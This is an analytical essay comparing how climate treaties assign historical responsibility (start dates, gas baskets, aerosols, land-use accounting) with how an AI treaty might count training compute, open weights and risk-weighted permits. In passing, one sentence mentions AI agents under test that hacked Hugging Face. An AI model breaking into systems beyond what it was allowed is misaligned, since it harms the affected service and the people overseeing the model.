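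Ignorance also matters less as an excuse over time. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, calls it an "extremely fleeting" basis for excluding past emissions, because each year adds emissions that nobody can excuse this way. If emissions had always grown by 2% a year and continued to do so, pre-1990 emissions would make up 49% of the cumulative total by 2026 and 30% by 2050. The argument over 1990 therefore matters most for treaties negotiated soon.

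Another argument for a late date is that many of the emitters are dead. By Kingston's rough estimate, people who have since died released about half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750. Neumayer notes that this argument would limit accountability to about the last 50 years. The start date would also have to move forward as people died, so any state could reduce its debt by waiting. Shue replies that the generations of an industrial society are connected, since a child born in Belgium in 1975 had advantages from earlier industry that a child born in Bangladesh did not.

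### States that split or merged

An early start date also means accounting for emissions from states that no longer exist. In the UNFCCC document, Brazil's rule was to split a former country's emissions among its successors according to their 1990 levels, as with Czechoslovakia's division into the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Where territories had been combined, as with France and French Guiana, Brazil added their emissions together. It departed from these rules when it had better data, but it had no figures for Lesotho or Namibia, and its figures for Ethiopia still included Eritrea.

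The rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that industry was distributed in the past as it was in 1990. The Czech lands industrialized well before most of Slovakia, which built much of its heavy industry after the Second World War. Brazil's rule therefore probably attributes to Slovakia some early emissions that came from Czech factories.

Neumayer would hold each new state accountable for emissions from the territory within its present borders, estimating them from its share of population or national income where records are missing. Neumayer also argues that critics exaggerate the problem of changing borders, because the borders of most large early emitters, such as those in North America and Western Europe, have been fairly stable. The Soviet Union is the big exception. Even a 1990 start date would not avoid the problem entirely, since the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and Czechoslovakia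 at the end of 1992.

### Emissions under colonial rule

MATCH assigned emissions to the country on whose territory they occurred. This makes India responsible for emissions under British rule and Indonesia for those under Dutch rule, although the people living there had little say in those emissions. The alternative is to assign colonial emissions to the ruling power.

In 2023, Carbon Brief calculated countries' shares of carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, counting emissions under colonial rule toward the ruling state. This raised the United Kingdom's share of the world total from about 3% to about 5% and nearly tripled the Netherlands' share. Much of the change comes from forest clearance in the colonies, so the result depends heavily on uncertain land-use data.

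The importance of colonial emissions also depends on the start date. Indonesia declared independence in 1945 and India became independent in 1947, so a 1950 start would exclude nearly all their emissions under colonial rule. Much of Africa was still under European rule in 1950, so that date would still include some colonial emissions there, while a 1990 start would exclude almost all of them. A former colony might therefore prefer an early date only if the formula also reassigned its emissions before independence to the colonial power.

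### Candidate dates for AI

An AI treaty that counted past contributions could start counting from the release of the first large language models, between about 2018 and 2020. Like 1850 for climate, this would cover nearly all the relevant activity. It could instead start in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It could also start when governments sign the treaty, but that would excuse all earlier activity.

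The argument from ignorance gives little support to the latest of these dates. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the Bletchley Declaration, the governments that signed it could not plausibly say that they had never considered the danger. Butt had to guess what early emitters would have done if they had known of the risks, but we already know that AI developers continued after acknowledging the risks of their technology.

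Developers still have a weaker defence, because signing a statement about catastrophic risk in general is different from knowing that a particular model is dangerous, and most AI models have caused no catastrophe. They are in roughly the position that Caney found hard to judge, where people have reason to think their actions *might* do great harm. That could justify a smaller duty for work done in the early 2020s, but not an exemption for everything done before a treaty.

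Moellendorf's point about notice is more useful to AI negotiators than it was to climate negotiators. The public statements gave notice of danger, but not of later duties in proportion to what states had built. Governments could give that notice now by announcing a start date before they finish negotiating. This would also remove an incentive to rush. If counting began only at signature, a state could train as many models as possible beforehand without adding to its total.

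AI raises a problem similar to that of empires and successor states. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California, and a developer can rent computing power in a third country. A state's historical contribution would therefore depend on whether contributions are assigned by territory or by control. Companies can also move or change owners much faster than borders change.

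### Why the date matters less for training compute

Suppose that an AI treaty measured each state's running total of training compute. The importance of the start date would then depend mostly on how fast compute has grown. If the amount used each year is g times the amount used the year before, and this has been going on for a long time, then:

share of the total from the latest n years = 1 − 1 ÷ gⁿ

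To see why, set the latest year's compute at 1. The year before used 1/g, the year before that 1/g², and so on. The series adds up to g ÷ (g − 1), so the latest year's share is 1 − 1/g. Removing the latest n years leaves the same series divided by gⁿ.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That estimate is two years old and describes individual models, not national totals, so the table also includes slower rates.

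| Yearly growth | Latest year's share of the total | Latest two years' share | Years that account for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 116 |
| 30% | 23% | 41% | 8.8 |
| Twofold | 50% | 75% | 3.3 |
| Fourfold | 75% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Fivefold | 80% | 96% | 1.4 |

The 2% row is a fair approximation for climate. Caney's figures put total carbon emissions from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 at 329 billion tonnes. Emissions in 2006 were 8.23 billion tonnes, or 2.5% of that total. About half of the total was emitted after the mid-1970s, which is close to the latest 35 years that steady growth of 2% a year would predict.

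With fourfold annual growth, all the training compute used before 2024 would make up only 1.6% of the total by the end of 2026. A hypothetical state that used 90% of the world's training compute through 2023 and 60% in each year since would then have a 60.5% share of the total if the formula counted everything, and 60% if it started in 2024. With growth of only 2% a year, the same change of start date would cut the state's share from 88% to 60%.

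Governments could therefore start counting from either the first language models or the Bletchley Declaration without much effect on anyone's share. Starting at signature would matter more at first, but compute from before signature would fall from 25% of the full total after one year to 1.6% after three.

### What would make the date matter again

These results depend on continued rapid growth, which chips, electricity and money will eventually limit. If developers' annual compute use levelled off, then a decade later the latest year would account for only about 9% of the cumulative total. Drafters of a treaty meant to last for decades should not assume that its start date will stay unimportant.

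The choice of indicator could also make the start date matter again. An old open-weight model can still be useful to someone who wants to do harm, so a formula might count each dangerous open model equally for as long as people use it, regardless of its training compute. If developers released ten such models a year for eight years, the latest year would account for an eighth of the total instead of three-quarters. Starting the count four years later would then remove half of the models.

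It is uncertain how much weight old models deserve. Newer models are usually more capable, so people may stop using the old ones. Training methods have also become more efficient, so a computing operation in 2026 achieves more than one in 2019. Both would be reasons to give the early years less weight. But users can modify an open model and publish the result, and a treaty would have to decide whether the original developer's state shares responsibility for the new version.

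Early leaders may also have gained advantages that total compute does not measure separately, such as experienced staff, customers and revenue to pay for the next generation of chips. This resembles Shue's point about the Belgian child. But a state that still leads in AI because of its early start probably also uses a large share of current compute, so the formula already counts much of the advantage. The start date would matter most for a state that led early, published methods or models that others still rely on, and then fell behind, much like Britain in the climate case.

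## Which gases to count and how to weigh them

Besides a start date, a formula needs a basket, the set of gases it counts. The choice matters because countries emit different mixes of gases. Power stations and cars release mainly carbon dioxide, while cattle, rice fields and leaking gas pipes release methane, and fertiliser releases nitrous oxide. Counting only carbon dioxide favours countries whose emissions come mostly from farming.

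Brazil's calculations counted only carbon dioxide. In the UNFCCC document, Brazil argued that this was good enough to compare Annex I (industrialised) countries with developing countries, because the other gases had a small effect and methane does not last long. Later estimates do not support that argument. In the figures CORDIS reports, methane and nitrous oxide account for 31% of the combined warming from carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide.

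### Strength, lifetime and time horizon

Brazil estimated that, while in the air, a tonne of methane traps 58 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of nitrous oxide 206 times as much. But in Brazil's model, only 8% of the methane remains after 30 years, compared with 80% of the carbon dioxide.

The usual way to add such gases together is global warming potential (GWP). This is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a chosen number of years, the time horizon, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same years. If each gas has a single lifetime, as in Brazil's model, then:

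GWP(H) = a × τ × (1 − e^(−H/τ)) ÷ [140 × (1 − e^(−H/140))]

H is the horizon in years, a is the gas's strength relative to carbon dioxide, τ is its lifetime, and 140 years is the lifetime Brazil used for carbon dioxide. The table uses Brazil's values for the strength of each gas and its lifetimes of 12.2 years for methane and 120 for nitrous oxide, but leaves out the further constants Brazil used to fit its model to MAGICC. The last column compares two hypothetical countries. Country A emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Country B emits 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane.

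| Time horizon | Weight of a tonne of methane | Weight of a tonne of nitrous oxide | Country B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 30.6 | 204 | 50% |
| 100 years | 9.9 | 196 | 37% |
| 500 years | 5.2 | 179 | 34% |

Methane's weight falls because nearly all of it is gone within a few decades, while carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat. Nitrous oxide lasts almost as long as carbon dioxide in this model, so its weight changes little. If the formula counted only carbon dioxide, B's share would be 29%.

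Brazil's figures make methane look too weak. *The forgotten 15% of global warming* (Borrego) puts methane at more than 80 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over its first 20 years. One reason for the difference is that methane also helps to form ozone, another greenhouse gas. *Trends and patterns in the contributions to cumulative radiative forcing* (Murphy and Ravishankara, 2018) puts methane's own heating effect at about 0.5 watts per square metre, or 0.8 with its effect on ozone. Another reason is that Brazil wrongly assumed a single lifetime for carbon dioxide.

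Better measurements would correct these weights but not settle the choice of horizon, which depends on whether governments care more about slowing warming in the next few decades or about the next century. A paper in *Science* led by climate scientist Ilissa Ocko proposed publishing the 20-year and 100-year values together, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential*. Publishing both would make the trade-off visible, but a formula that assigns duties would still need one value or a rule for combining the two.

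### Does measuring temperature remove the choice?

Brazil claimed that its method "replaces completely" global warming potential and avoids an arbitrary time horizon, because it compares gases by the temperature rise they cause. But someone still has to choose the year in which to evaluate that rise.

In Brazil's 1997 equations, the warming from a tonne of gas is proportional to all the heat it has trapped since it was emitted. GWP adds up the same quantity, so Brazil's method also has a time horizon, which runs from the year of emission to the year of evaluation. On the simplified basis used in the table, with 2020 as the evaluation year, a tonne of methane counts as much as 31 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it was emitted in 2001 and 56 tonnes if it was emitted in 2019.

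The five-year compliance periods in the draft articles would have made the time horizon very short. Within one period, each tonne of methane would have counted as at least 48 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A government could have met much of its target by cutting methane, even if that did little to limit warming a century later.

The evaluation year matters even more once Brazil's equations are corrected to account for heat loss, because the warming from a short-lived gas then fades after the gas has gone. The year also matters when carbon dioxide is the only gas counted. In Brazil's charts, the Annex I countries' share of the warming from carbon dioxide falls from 88% in 1990 to 83% in 2010 and 80% in 2020, as emissions from developing countries grow.

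Murphy and Ravishankara similarly found that the shares of nine world regions depended more on future emissions and on whether they were compared today or in 2100 than on whether the measure was trapped heat, ocean heat or temperature. For every region, gas already in the air will have a larger heating effect between 2018 and 2100 than the region's emissions had between 1900 and 2017, after subtracting the effect of pollution that cools the planet.

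Brazil's approach has one advantage over GWP. Governments that want to limit warming by a particular date have a reason to evaluate contributions at that date, whereas a 100-year horizon has no obvious connection to any goal.

### What changes with the basket

MATCH tested wider and narrower baskets of gases. Adding ozone precursors, which react in sunlight to form ozone, raised the Middle East's share of the warming from 2.0% to 2.4%, according to the group's final report to the UNFCCC. The change is small in global terms, but if duties were proportional to warming, it would increase the region's duty by a fifth.

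Counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, rather than all the Kyoto gases and land-use change, raised the OECD's share by 21 percentage points and lowered Asia's by 14. Applying these changes to MATCH's default shares would take the OECD from about 40% to 61% and Asia from 24% to 10%. Moving the start date from 1890 to 1990 changed the OECD's share by only 6 points.

This test leaves out emissions from clearing land as well as methane and nitrous oxide, so the 21 points reflect both choices. Separating their effects would take two more calculations, one with all the gases but no land-use change and one with carbon dioxide from every source. Both choices probably matter, since MATCH found that leaving out either land-use change or the other gases shifted shares substantially for a third of countries.

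The narrow basket of gases has the best data and gives developing countries the smallest share of responsibility. Their governments can therefore defend it on technical grounds while benefiting from it. Skeie and colleagues found that choices of method can even change how countries rank.

Some researchers also weigh emissions by their circumstances. *Countries contributions to climate change* tests the effect of deducting emissions that meet basic needs, and of discounting old emissions because technology was less efficient then. Developed countries' share of cumulative emissions can be as high as 80%, depending on which of these and other choices are made. Such adjustments may be fair, but they have no basis in physics, and negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a basic need.

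A basket can also become outdated. *Integrating indirect greenhouse gases into climate frameworks* (Ocko, Lamarque and colleagues, 2026) estimates that emissions outside the Kyoto basket cause about 0.3°C, or 15%, of present warming. About 80% of this comes from indirect greenhouse gases such as carbon monoxide, which trap little heat themselves but increase the amount of other greenhouse gases. Their contribution, around 0.24°C, is three times the warming that CORDIS attributes to nitrous oxide, which has been in the basket from the start.

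Ocko and colleagues attribute the omission largely to how little scientists knew when governments drafted the protocol. According to Borrego, the IPCC is due to publish guidance on counting more of these pollutants in 2027, 30 years after Kyoto. An AI treaty that listed the activities it covered could go out of date much sooner.

### Should pollution that cools the planet earn credit?

Burning coal also produces aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. They stay in the air for only weeks. Murphy and Ravishankara found that the aerosols' cooling almost cancelled the heating from greenhouse gases while regions were industrialising quickly with few pollution controls, as in North America and Europe in the mid-twentieth century and China in the 1990s and 2000s.

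The reason is that carbon dioxide accumulates, while the aerosols in the air come only from current emissions. Suppose a region's coal use grows by 5% a year for many decades. If we ignore natural absorption, its accumulated carbon dioxide stays equal to about 21 years of emissions at the current rate. Aerosol emissions also grow by 5% a year, so the cooling keeps pace with the heating. If coal use then levels off, the cooling stops growing while carbon dioxide keeps building up. After 21 years, the accumulated carbon dioxide has doubled, and the aerosols offset only half as large a fraction of its effect. Pollution controls cut the aerosols themselves, so this fraction falls even faster.

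Including aerosols makes national shares less certain. Two studies estimated countries' shares of radiative forcing, which is how much emissions and land use change the balance between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it loses to space. Fu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The contributions of individual countries and regions to the global radiative forcing*, put the United States at 21.9% in 2014 and China at 8.6%, with an uncertainty of 7.0 points either way for China. Su, Tachiiri and colleagues (2020), in *Source attributions of radiative forcing by regions, sectors, and climate forcers*, put the United States at about 17% and China at 12% by 2016, with an uncertainty of 4 points for China. If duties were proportional to these shares, the United States' duty would be about 2.5 times China's using the first study and 1.4 times using the second.

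China has since cleaned up much of its air. In *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of cutting East Asian sulphate emissions by 75%, close to the reduction since about 2010. They ran eight climate models ten times each with weak air-quality policies everywhere, and again with strong policies in East Asia alone. The clean-up raised the global temperature by 0.07 ± 0.05°C. Results varied considerably between models, with one warming by 0.15°C and another cooling slightly.

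These results show the problem with giving states credit for the cooling from their aerosols. China's share of about 12% in the first edition of Jones and colleagues' dataset amounts to roughly 0.19°C of warming. If a formula had subtracted the cooling from East Asian pollution, most of it Chinese, the clean-up would have raised China's figure by as much as 0.07°C. China would have faced a heavier duty for making its air safer to breathe, although its greenhouse gases had not changed.

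The argument for crediting states for aerosol cooling is that a formula based on temperature should count everything that changes temperature. This has some force for dividing compensation for past losses, because the warming that aerosols prevented did no damage at the time. It is much weaker for dividing emission cuts, because the carbon dioxide is still in the air and will cause the warming once the aerosols have gone. Aerosols also harm health and can alter rainfall even when they balance the heating. A formula for emission cuts should therefore leave them out, or at most report their cooling separately.

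### What an AI basket would contain

An AI treaty would also have to decide which activities to count. Plausible candidates are training models, running them at scale, releasing open weights and deploying models with weak safeguards. The table compares them by what remains after the activity ends, which is the nearest equivalent to a gas's lifetime, and by the unit a treaty might use.

| Activity | What remains afterwards | Possible unit | Main difficulty |
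|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | The model, until its developer deletes it | Arithmetic operations | The same number of operations can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one |
| Running models at scale | Any harm already done, but not the computing itself | Arithmetic operations or requests | The risk depends on what people use the model for |
| Releasing open weights | Copies, for as long as anyone keeps them | Number of models, weighted by capability | Nobody can track every copy and modified version |
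| Deploying with weak safeguards | The weakness, until the developer fixes it or withdraws the model | Share of misuse attempts that succeed in a standard test | States have no agreed test |

Training is the easiest to count. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. The paper describes the common threshold of 10^26 operations as meant to rise over time, so that it covers only a small number of the most advanced systems. If the threshold rose fourfold a year, a model that just reached it would be at a quarter of the new threshold a year later.

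A rising threshold resembles a gas's lifetime, because old models drop out of the count. But methane disappears from the air, while an old model can still do everything it could do before. It may become less dangerous as defences improve, though nobody has measured how fast. A rising threshold is useful for deciding which new models to inspect, but it is a poor reason to stop counting the old ones.

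*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting the main training run and leaving out later fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, because regulators would otherwise have to remeasure the model after each change. But fine-tuning can make a model significantly more capable. Like counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, this approach includes the part that is easiest to measure and leaves out others that matter.

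Counting only training would also leave out most of what models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) point out that risks increasingly come from the computing power used to run models and from the software connected to them. If a treaty held states responsible only for training, developers could train smaller models and use more computing power on each answer.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose the opposite basket. They would limit the power that companies use to run models for consumers but exempt training, because they fear that limiting it would damage research. They estimate that an average request to a large model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations and that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion requests a day. That comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 operations a year, close to the 10^27 they give for training one leading model. Counting only training or only consumer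 use could therefore miss a large part of a company's computing.

Bornstein and Bedi's basket suits their goals of making AI more efficient and helping smaller companies compete. It would work less well for a safety treaty because it would leave out systems still being tested, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

Training and running AI models can both be measured in arithmetic operations, but this does not make their risks comparable. Methane and carbon dioxide are both measured in tonnes, yet scientists still had to work out how much heat a tonne of each traps. No equivalent figure exists for comparing the risk from an operation used in training with the risk from one used to answer a request. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds, and dividing duties among states would be such a decision.

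Open weights are the closest AI equivalent to carbon dioxide because they persist, but it is hard to decide how much each release should count. A treaty that counted all models equally would treat a small translation program like a system that could help someone design a weapon. Counting downloads would be no better, since one capable group may do more harm than a million ordinary users.

Weak safeguards make the other activities more dangerous, so it makes more sense to use them as a weight on those activities than to count them separately. Strong safeguards then reduce a state's total, which raises the same question about credit as aerosols do. A closed model's safeguards may prevent harm only while its developer maintains them, and if someone steals the model, its full capabilities are exposed. But safeguards are worth encouraging, unlike air pollution, so the case for credit is stronger,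 though the credit should last only as long as the protection.

### Risk-weighted permits as an exchange rate

Christoph proposes one way to apply such a weight. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, limit the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to hold permits for the compute they used. Each developer would have a risk multiplier set through independent evaluations, so one with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Developers could trade permits, and random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

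Christoph compares this to banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposal covers companies, not shares of duty among states, but the arithmetic would be the same:

state's share = (its compute × its multiplier) ÷ (sum of compute × multiplier for all states)

The numbers in this example are invented. State A uses 60 units of training compute and state B uses 40, and only the multipliers change.

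| Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Weighted compute of A | Weighted compute of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 82% |

A's share ranges from 33% to 82% although neither state's compute changes. Even if an inspector measured every operation perfectly, the result would still depend mainly on the evaluators. In the second row, after an adjustment of just 20% for each state, A no longer has the larger share.

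Climate negotiators also needed a weight for methane, which differs about threefold depending on whether warming is measured over 20 or 100 years. But once negotiators choose the time horizon, scientists can calculate the weight from measurements, and it is the same for every country. An AI multiplier would differ between developers and would rest on judgements about events that have mostly not happened.

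States would also have an incentive to favour lenient evaluators. Christoph suggests that groups of countries could recognise one another's audits, which would reduce costs for developers. If the multipliers also determined national duties, each government would gain whenever its own auditors gave its companies low multipliers. An international panel could set them instead, and a treaty could limit their range. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, A's share in the example could vary only between 50% and 69%, but the formula would then not reflect larger differences in risk.

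The initial distribution of permits matters too. Christoph would auction them and use some of the revenue to help poorer countries audit and evaluate AI. Existing carbon markets often give permits away. Bornstein and Bedi describe one method, grandfathering, that allocates permits according to past emissions, so the companies that polluted most receive the most permits, which is the reverse of historical responsibility.

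Governments could avoid needing an exchange rate by agreeing a separate duty for each activity, such as a limit on training, a testing requirement before the release of open weights and a minimum standard for safeguards. They would lose the flexibility that Brazil wanted countries to have in choosing their own mix of gases, but that flexibility depends on knowing how much of one gas is equivalent to a tonne of another. Until researchers can make a similar comparison for AI, separate duties are safer because a state could not offset a dangerous open-weight release by training fewer models.

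## Whether to count land use

Land-use change and forestry is the least certain part of emissions accounts. It covers emissions from clearing forest and other land, and the carbon dioxide removed by growing vegetation. It matters more to a formula that counts historical emissions than to one that counts only current ones. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) attributes to land use 33% of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850, but only 12% of what they emitted between 2015 and 2024.

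### How land emits and removes carbon

Forests store carbon in wood, roots, fallen leaves and soil. When a farmer burns a forest to make a field, much of that carbon enters the air within days. The stumps and roots then rot over several years, and the soil may lose carbon for longer. Drained peatland also releases carbon as it decays or burns. Trees that grow back take carbon out of the air again, but slowly.

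Because of this difference in speed, a country can keep its forest area constant and still emit carbon. Suppose that clearing a hectare of mature forest releases 150 tonnes of carbon at once, and that a regrowing hectare takes up 2.5 tonnes a year for 60 years. If landowners clear one hectare every year and let another regrow, the country's net emissions are 147.5 tonnes in the first year and 75 in the thirtieth. Emissions and removals balance only in the sixtieth year, by which time the country has added about 4,400 tonnes to the air.

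For 2015 to 2024, Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that deforestation released 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year worldwide and that regrowing forests removed 1.3 billion. They put net emissions at 1.4 billion tonnes a year after including logging, peat and smaller changes. Less than half of the removal came from land that people had permanently returned to forest. The rest came from plots that farmers clear, cultivate and abandon in turn, so they are likely to clear much of this land again.

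### Why the estimates disagree

Fossil emissions are fairly easy to calculate because governments and energy companies record how much fuel people buy. To estimate emissions from land use, researchers mostly use "bookkeeping" models, which multiply the area that changed use by the carbon it held and spread the gains and losses over time. For this, researchers need records of what grew on each piece of land, when it was cleared and what happened to it afterwards, and few countries have kept such records for long.

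*Can we reconcile differences in estimates of carbon fluxes from land-use change* (2008), a MATCH study by Ito, Penner and colleagues, compared six data sets on changes in land area in the 1990s and seven estimates of the resulting emissions. The models' results ranged from a removal of 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year to an emission of 1.4 billion.

Some of the disagreement came from technical choices. One data set divided the world into cells about 300 kilometres wide at the equator, so new clearing in one part of a cell could cancel abandoned farmland in another. The two may cancel in area but not in carbon, as the example above shows. For the United States, the estimates differed mainly in their figures for dead leaves and soil, and for Brazil, in their figures for how much land farmers had converted.

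The group's consolidated estimate was that land use added 0.96 billion tonnes a year to the air. But according to MATCH's final report to the UNFCCC, governments' own reported figures added up to a removal of 0.24 billion tonnes.

In *Why land-use emissions have fallen by a third this century* (Keating, 2026), Julia Pongratz of the University of Munich says that scientists can measure the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air, but not how much of it results from human activity. They have to estimate the human share with models, which give different results.

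The effect on national shares can be large. When MATCH changed data sets, Latin America's share fell from 14% to 8%, which would have cut a duty proportional to warming by 43% even though the region's actual emissions were the same. If only Latin America's estimated contribution had changed, it would have had to fall by nearly half to produce this result. Every other region's share would then have risen by about 7%, taking the United States from 20% to just over 21%.

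Estimates of land-use emissions are still very uncertain. *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, published in November, puts land-use emissions in 2025 at 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon, plus or minus 0.7, and fossil emissions at 10.5 billion, plus or minus 0.5. The margin is 58% of the land-use figure and 5% of the fossil figure. Land use therefore adds more uncertainty to the total than fossil fuels do, although it emits about a ninth as much.

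Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate land-use emissions since 1850 at 250 billion tonnes, plus or minus 60 billion. Estimates from their three bookkeeping models range from 210 to 290 billion, while models that simulate vegetation growth average 160 billion. The bookkeeping models agree much more closely on the last decade, at 1.3 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. But the researchers had just dropped a fourth model, which gave the lowest results, because it lacked recent data and ignored changes in how much carbon vegetation holds. The remaining models also disagree more about individual components, such as shifting cultivation, and about regions than they do about the global total, which matters because a formula requires national figures.

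Two other recent papers show how much depends on these estimates. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* raises the estimate of land-use emissions and lowers the estimate of natural uptake by land. Researchers had disagreed about whether a growing fraction of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, because the answer depends on the estimate of land-use emissions. *Multi-source land-use emissions reveal rising airborne fraction* (2026) finds that the fraction rose from about 40% in 1959 to 47% in 2024.

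### Who gains from leaving it out

Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo produced 57% of the world's net land-use emissions between 2015 and 2024. A formula that ignored land use would favour them and put a larger share of the responsibility on countries that emit mainly by burning fuel.

Brazil's own interests in 1997 were mixed. Its draft articles covered net emissions, meaning emissions minus human-made removals by sinks such as forests, but its worked illustration left out land use. In the UNFCCC document, Brazil wrote that other sectors, such as land-use change, "can be easily incorporated". This proved far too optimistic.

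Leaving out land use lowered the developing countries' share in Brazil's comparison with industrialised (Annex I) countries. But Brazil itself had no emissions target. The omission may even have reduced its claim on the clean development fund, because counting deforestation would probably have raised the limit on that claim above the 3% in the illustration.

A formula limited to fossil fuels also gives a country no credit for protecting its forests or restoring its peatland. Keating reports that global land-use emissions have declined since the 2000s mainly because deforestation fell in Brazil after the government introduced an action plan in 2004. According to Pongratz, Indonesia has restored water to more drained peatland since 2017 than Europe has in its entire history.

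Counting land use only from a late start date would be unfair in the opposite direction. European farmers cleared much of their continent's forest before 1850, so even the earliest start date in common use excludes that clearing. Today, new forests remove the most carbon dioxide in China, the United States and the European Union. Friedlingstein and colleagues attribute this partly to forests growing back after the losses of earlier centuries. With a late start date, a country can receive credit for the regrowth without being held responsible for the earlier clearing.

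Suppose country A released 100 units of carbon by clearing forest before 1950, and regrowth has removed 20 units since 1990. Country B has released 60 units, all since 1990. If the count starts in 1850, A's total is 80 and B's share of the joint total is 43%. If it starts in 1990, A's total is minus 20, the joint total is 40, and B's share is 150%. In practice, fossil emissions would keep most countries' totals positive, but A's credit for regrowth would still shift part of the duty to B.

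Some of the clearing also serves foreign customers. Pongratz told Keating that exports drive much of the deforestation in Brazil and Indonesia, while population growth and small farms matter more in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. MATCH's territorial rule assigns all these emissions to the country where the trees stood.

### Which removals deserve credit

Trees absorb carbon for several reasons, and governments disagree about which of them should count. *Mind the gap* distinguishes direct human effects, such as planting or clearing, from indirect human effects and natural ones. For example, extra carbon dioxide in the air makes trees grow faster. This is an indirect human effect because people emitted the gas, but the forest's owner did nothing to cause the extra growth.

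All these effects act on the same trees at the same time, so observers cannot separate them. *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks* explains that global carbon models count only the direct effects as human-made. National inventories instead use a practical rule that treats nearly all emissions and removals on "managed land" as human-made. Each country decides which of its land is managed and can include forests that serve an ecological or social purpose.

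This difference largely explains why governments' totals are so much lower than the models'. For 2015 to 2024, the models show a net emission of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while the national inventories show a net removal of 1.0 billion. Friedlingstein and colleagues subtracted the natural uptake in managed forests, about 1.9 billion tonnes, from the models' figure. The result was a net removal of 0.5 billion, which closed about four-fifths of the gap. They regard each definition as valid for its own purpose, but a formula has to use one of them.

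The inventory rule also lets a government report more carbon removals by reclassifying land as managed. According to *Delineating managed land for reporting national greenhouse gas emissions and removals*, Brazil added 59 million hectares of managed land between 2002 and 2010, mostly in Amazonia. These forests took up 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, most likely because of extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen in the environment rather than management.

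There is a reasonable case for giving credit anyway, since the uptake is real and a country that keeps its forest gives up the income from clearing it. But credit for indirect effects would reward countries for having a lot of forest, and the reward would grow as the rest of the world emitted more. It could also count the same carbon twice. Climate models already include the land's absorption of part of each year's emissions, which lowers every country's calculated warming, and the credit would subtract that uptake again from the forest owners' emissions.

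The Kyoto Protocol used a rough compromise. Because forest growth includes these indirect effects, its rules reduced the credit for forest management by 85% and capped what remained, as Ito and colleagues note. In the 1990s the United States reported removals equal to about 12% of its emissions from fossil fuels and cement, more than the 7% cut it accepted at Kyoto. If all of those removals had come from forest management, the discount would have reduced the credit for them to less than 2% of those emissions.

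Even direct effects are hard to count. The IPCC's *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* sets out seven ways of defining activities such as afforestation and deforestation, and shows that they lead to different carbon totals. Removals may also be temporary, because a forest that earned credit one year can burn the next.

### Four ways to handle a badly measured contribution

Land use contributes to warming, but its emissions are badly measured and unevenly spread across countries. The uneven spread causes most of the difficulty. If every country's land-use emissions were the same proportion of its fossil emissions, counting them would not change any country's share.

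Negotiators could exclude an uncertain land-use contribution, include a central estimate, report it separately, or apply a cautious default, which is a high estimate that stands until a country proves a lower one. Suppose state A has 80 units of fossil emissions and 5 units of well-measured land-use emissions. State B has 20 units of fossil emissions and somewhere between 10 and 50 from land use.

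| Response | B's share of the duty | Whom it favours | Incentive to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 20% | Countries that are clearing forest | None |
| Include a central estimate of 30 | 37% | Countries whose true figure is above the estimate | Only for countries that expect a lower figure |
| Report it separately | 20%, with land use in its own account | Countries that are clearing forest, though everyone can see their emissions | Weak, through publicity and later negotiations |
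| Apply a default of 50 | 45% | Countries with good records | Strong, for nearly every country without them |

A seemingly neutral central estimate encourages governments to measure their emissions only when they expect a lower figure. If B suspects that its true figure is 15, it will measure carefully and publish the result, which lowers its share to 29%, but it will keep the estimate if it suspects 45. Once the countries with low emissions have published their figures, those still relying on the estimate probably emit more than it assumes, so negotiators would have to keep raising it.

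The default gives B a reason to measure even if its true figure is 45. But it penalises countries that cannot afford satellites, forest surveys and trained staff, so it would be fair only if richer countries paid for the monitoring. For removals, the default can be a low figure that applies until a country proves a higher one. Kyoto's 85% discount was similar, except that a country could not avoid it by providing better evidence.

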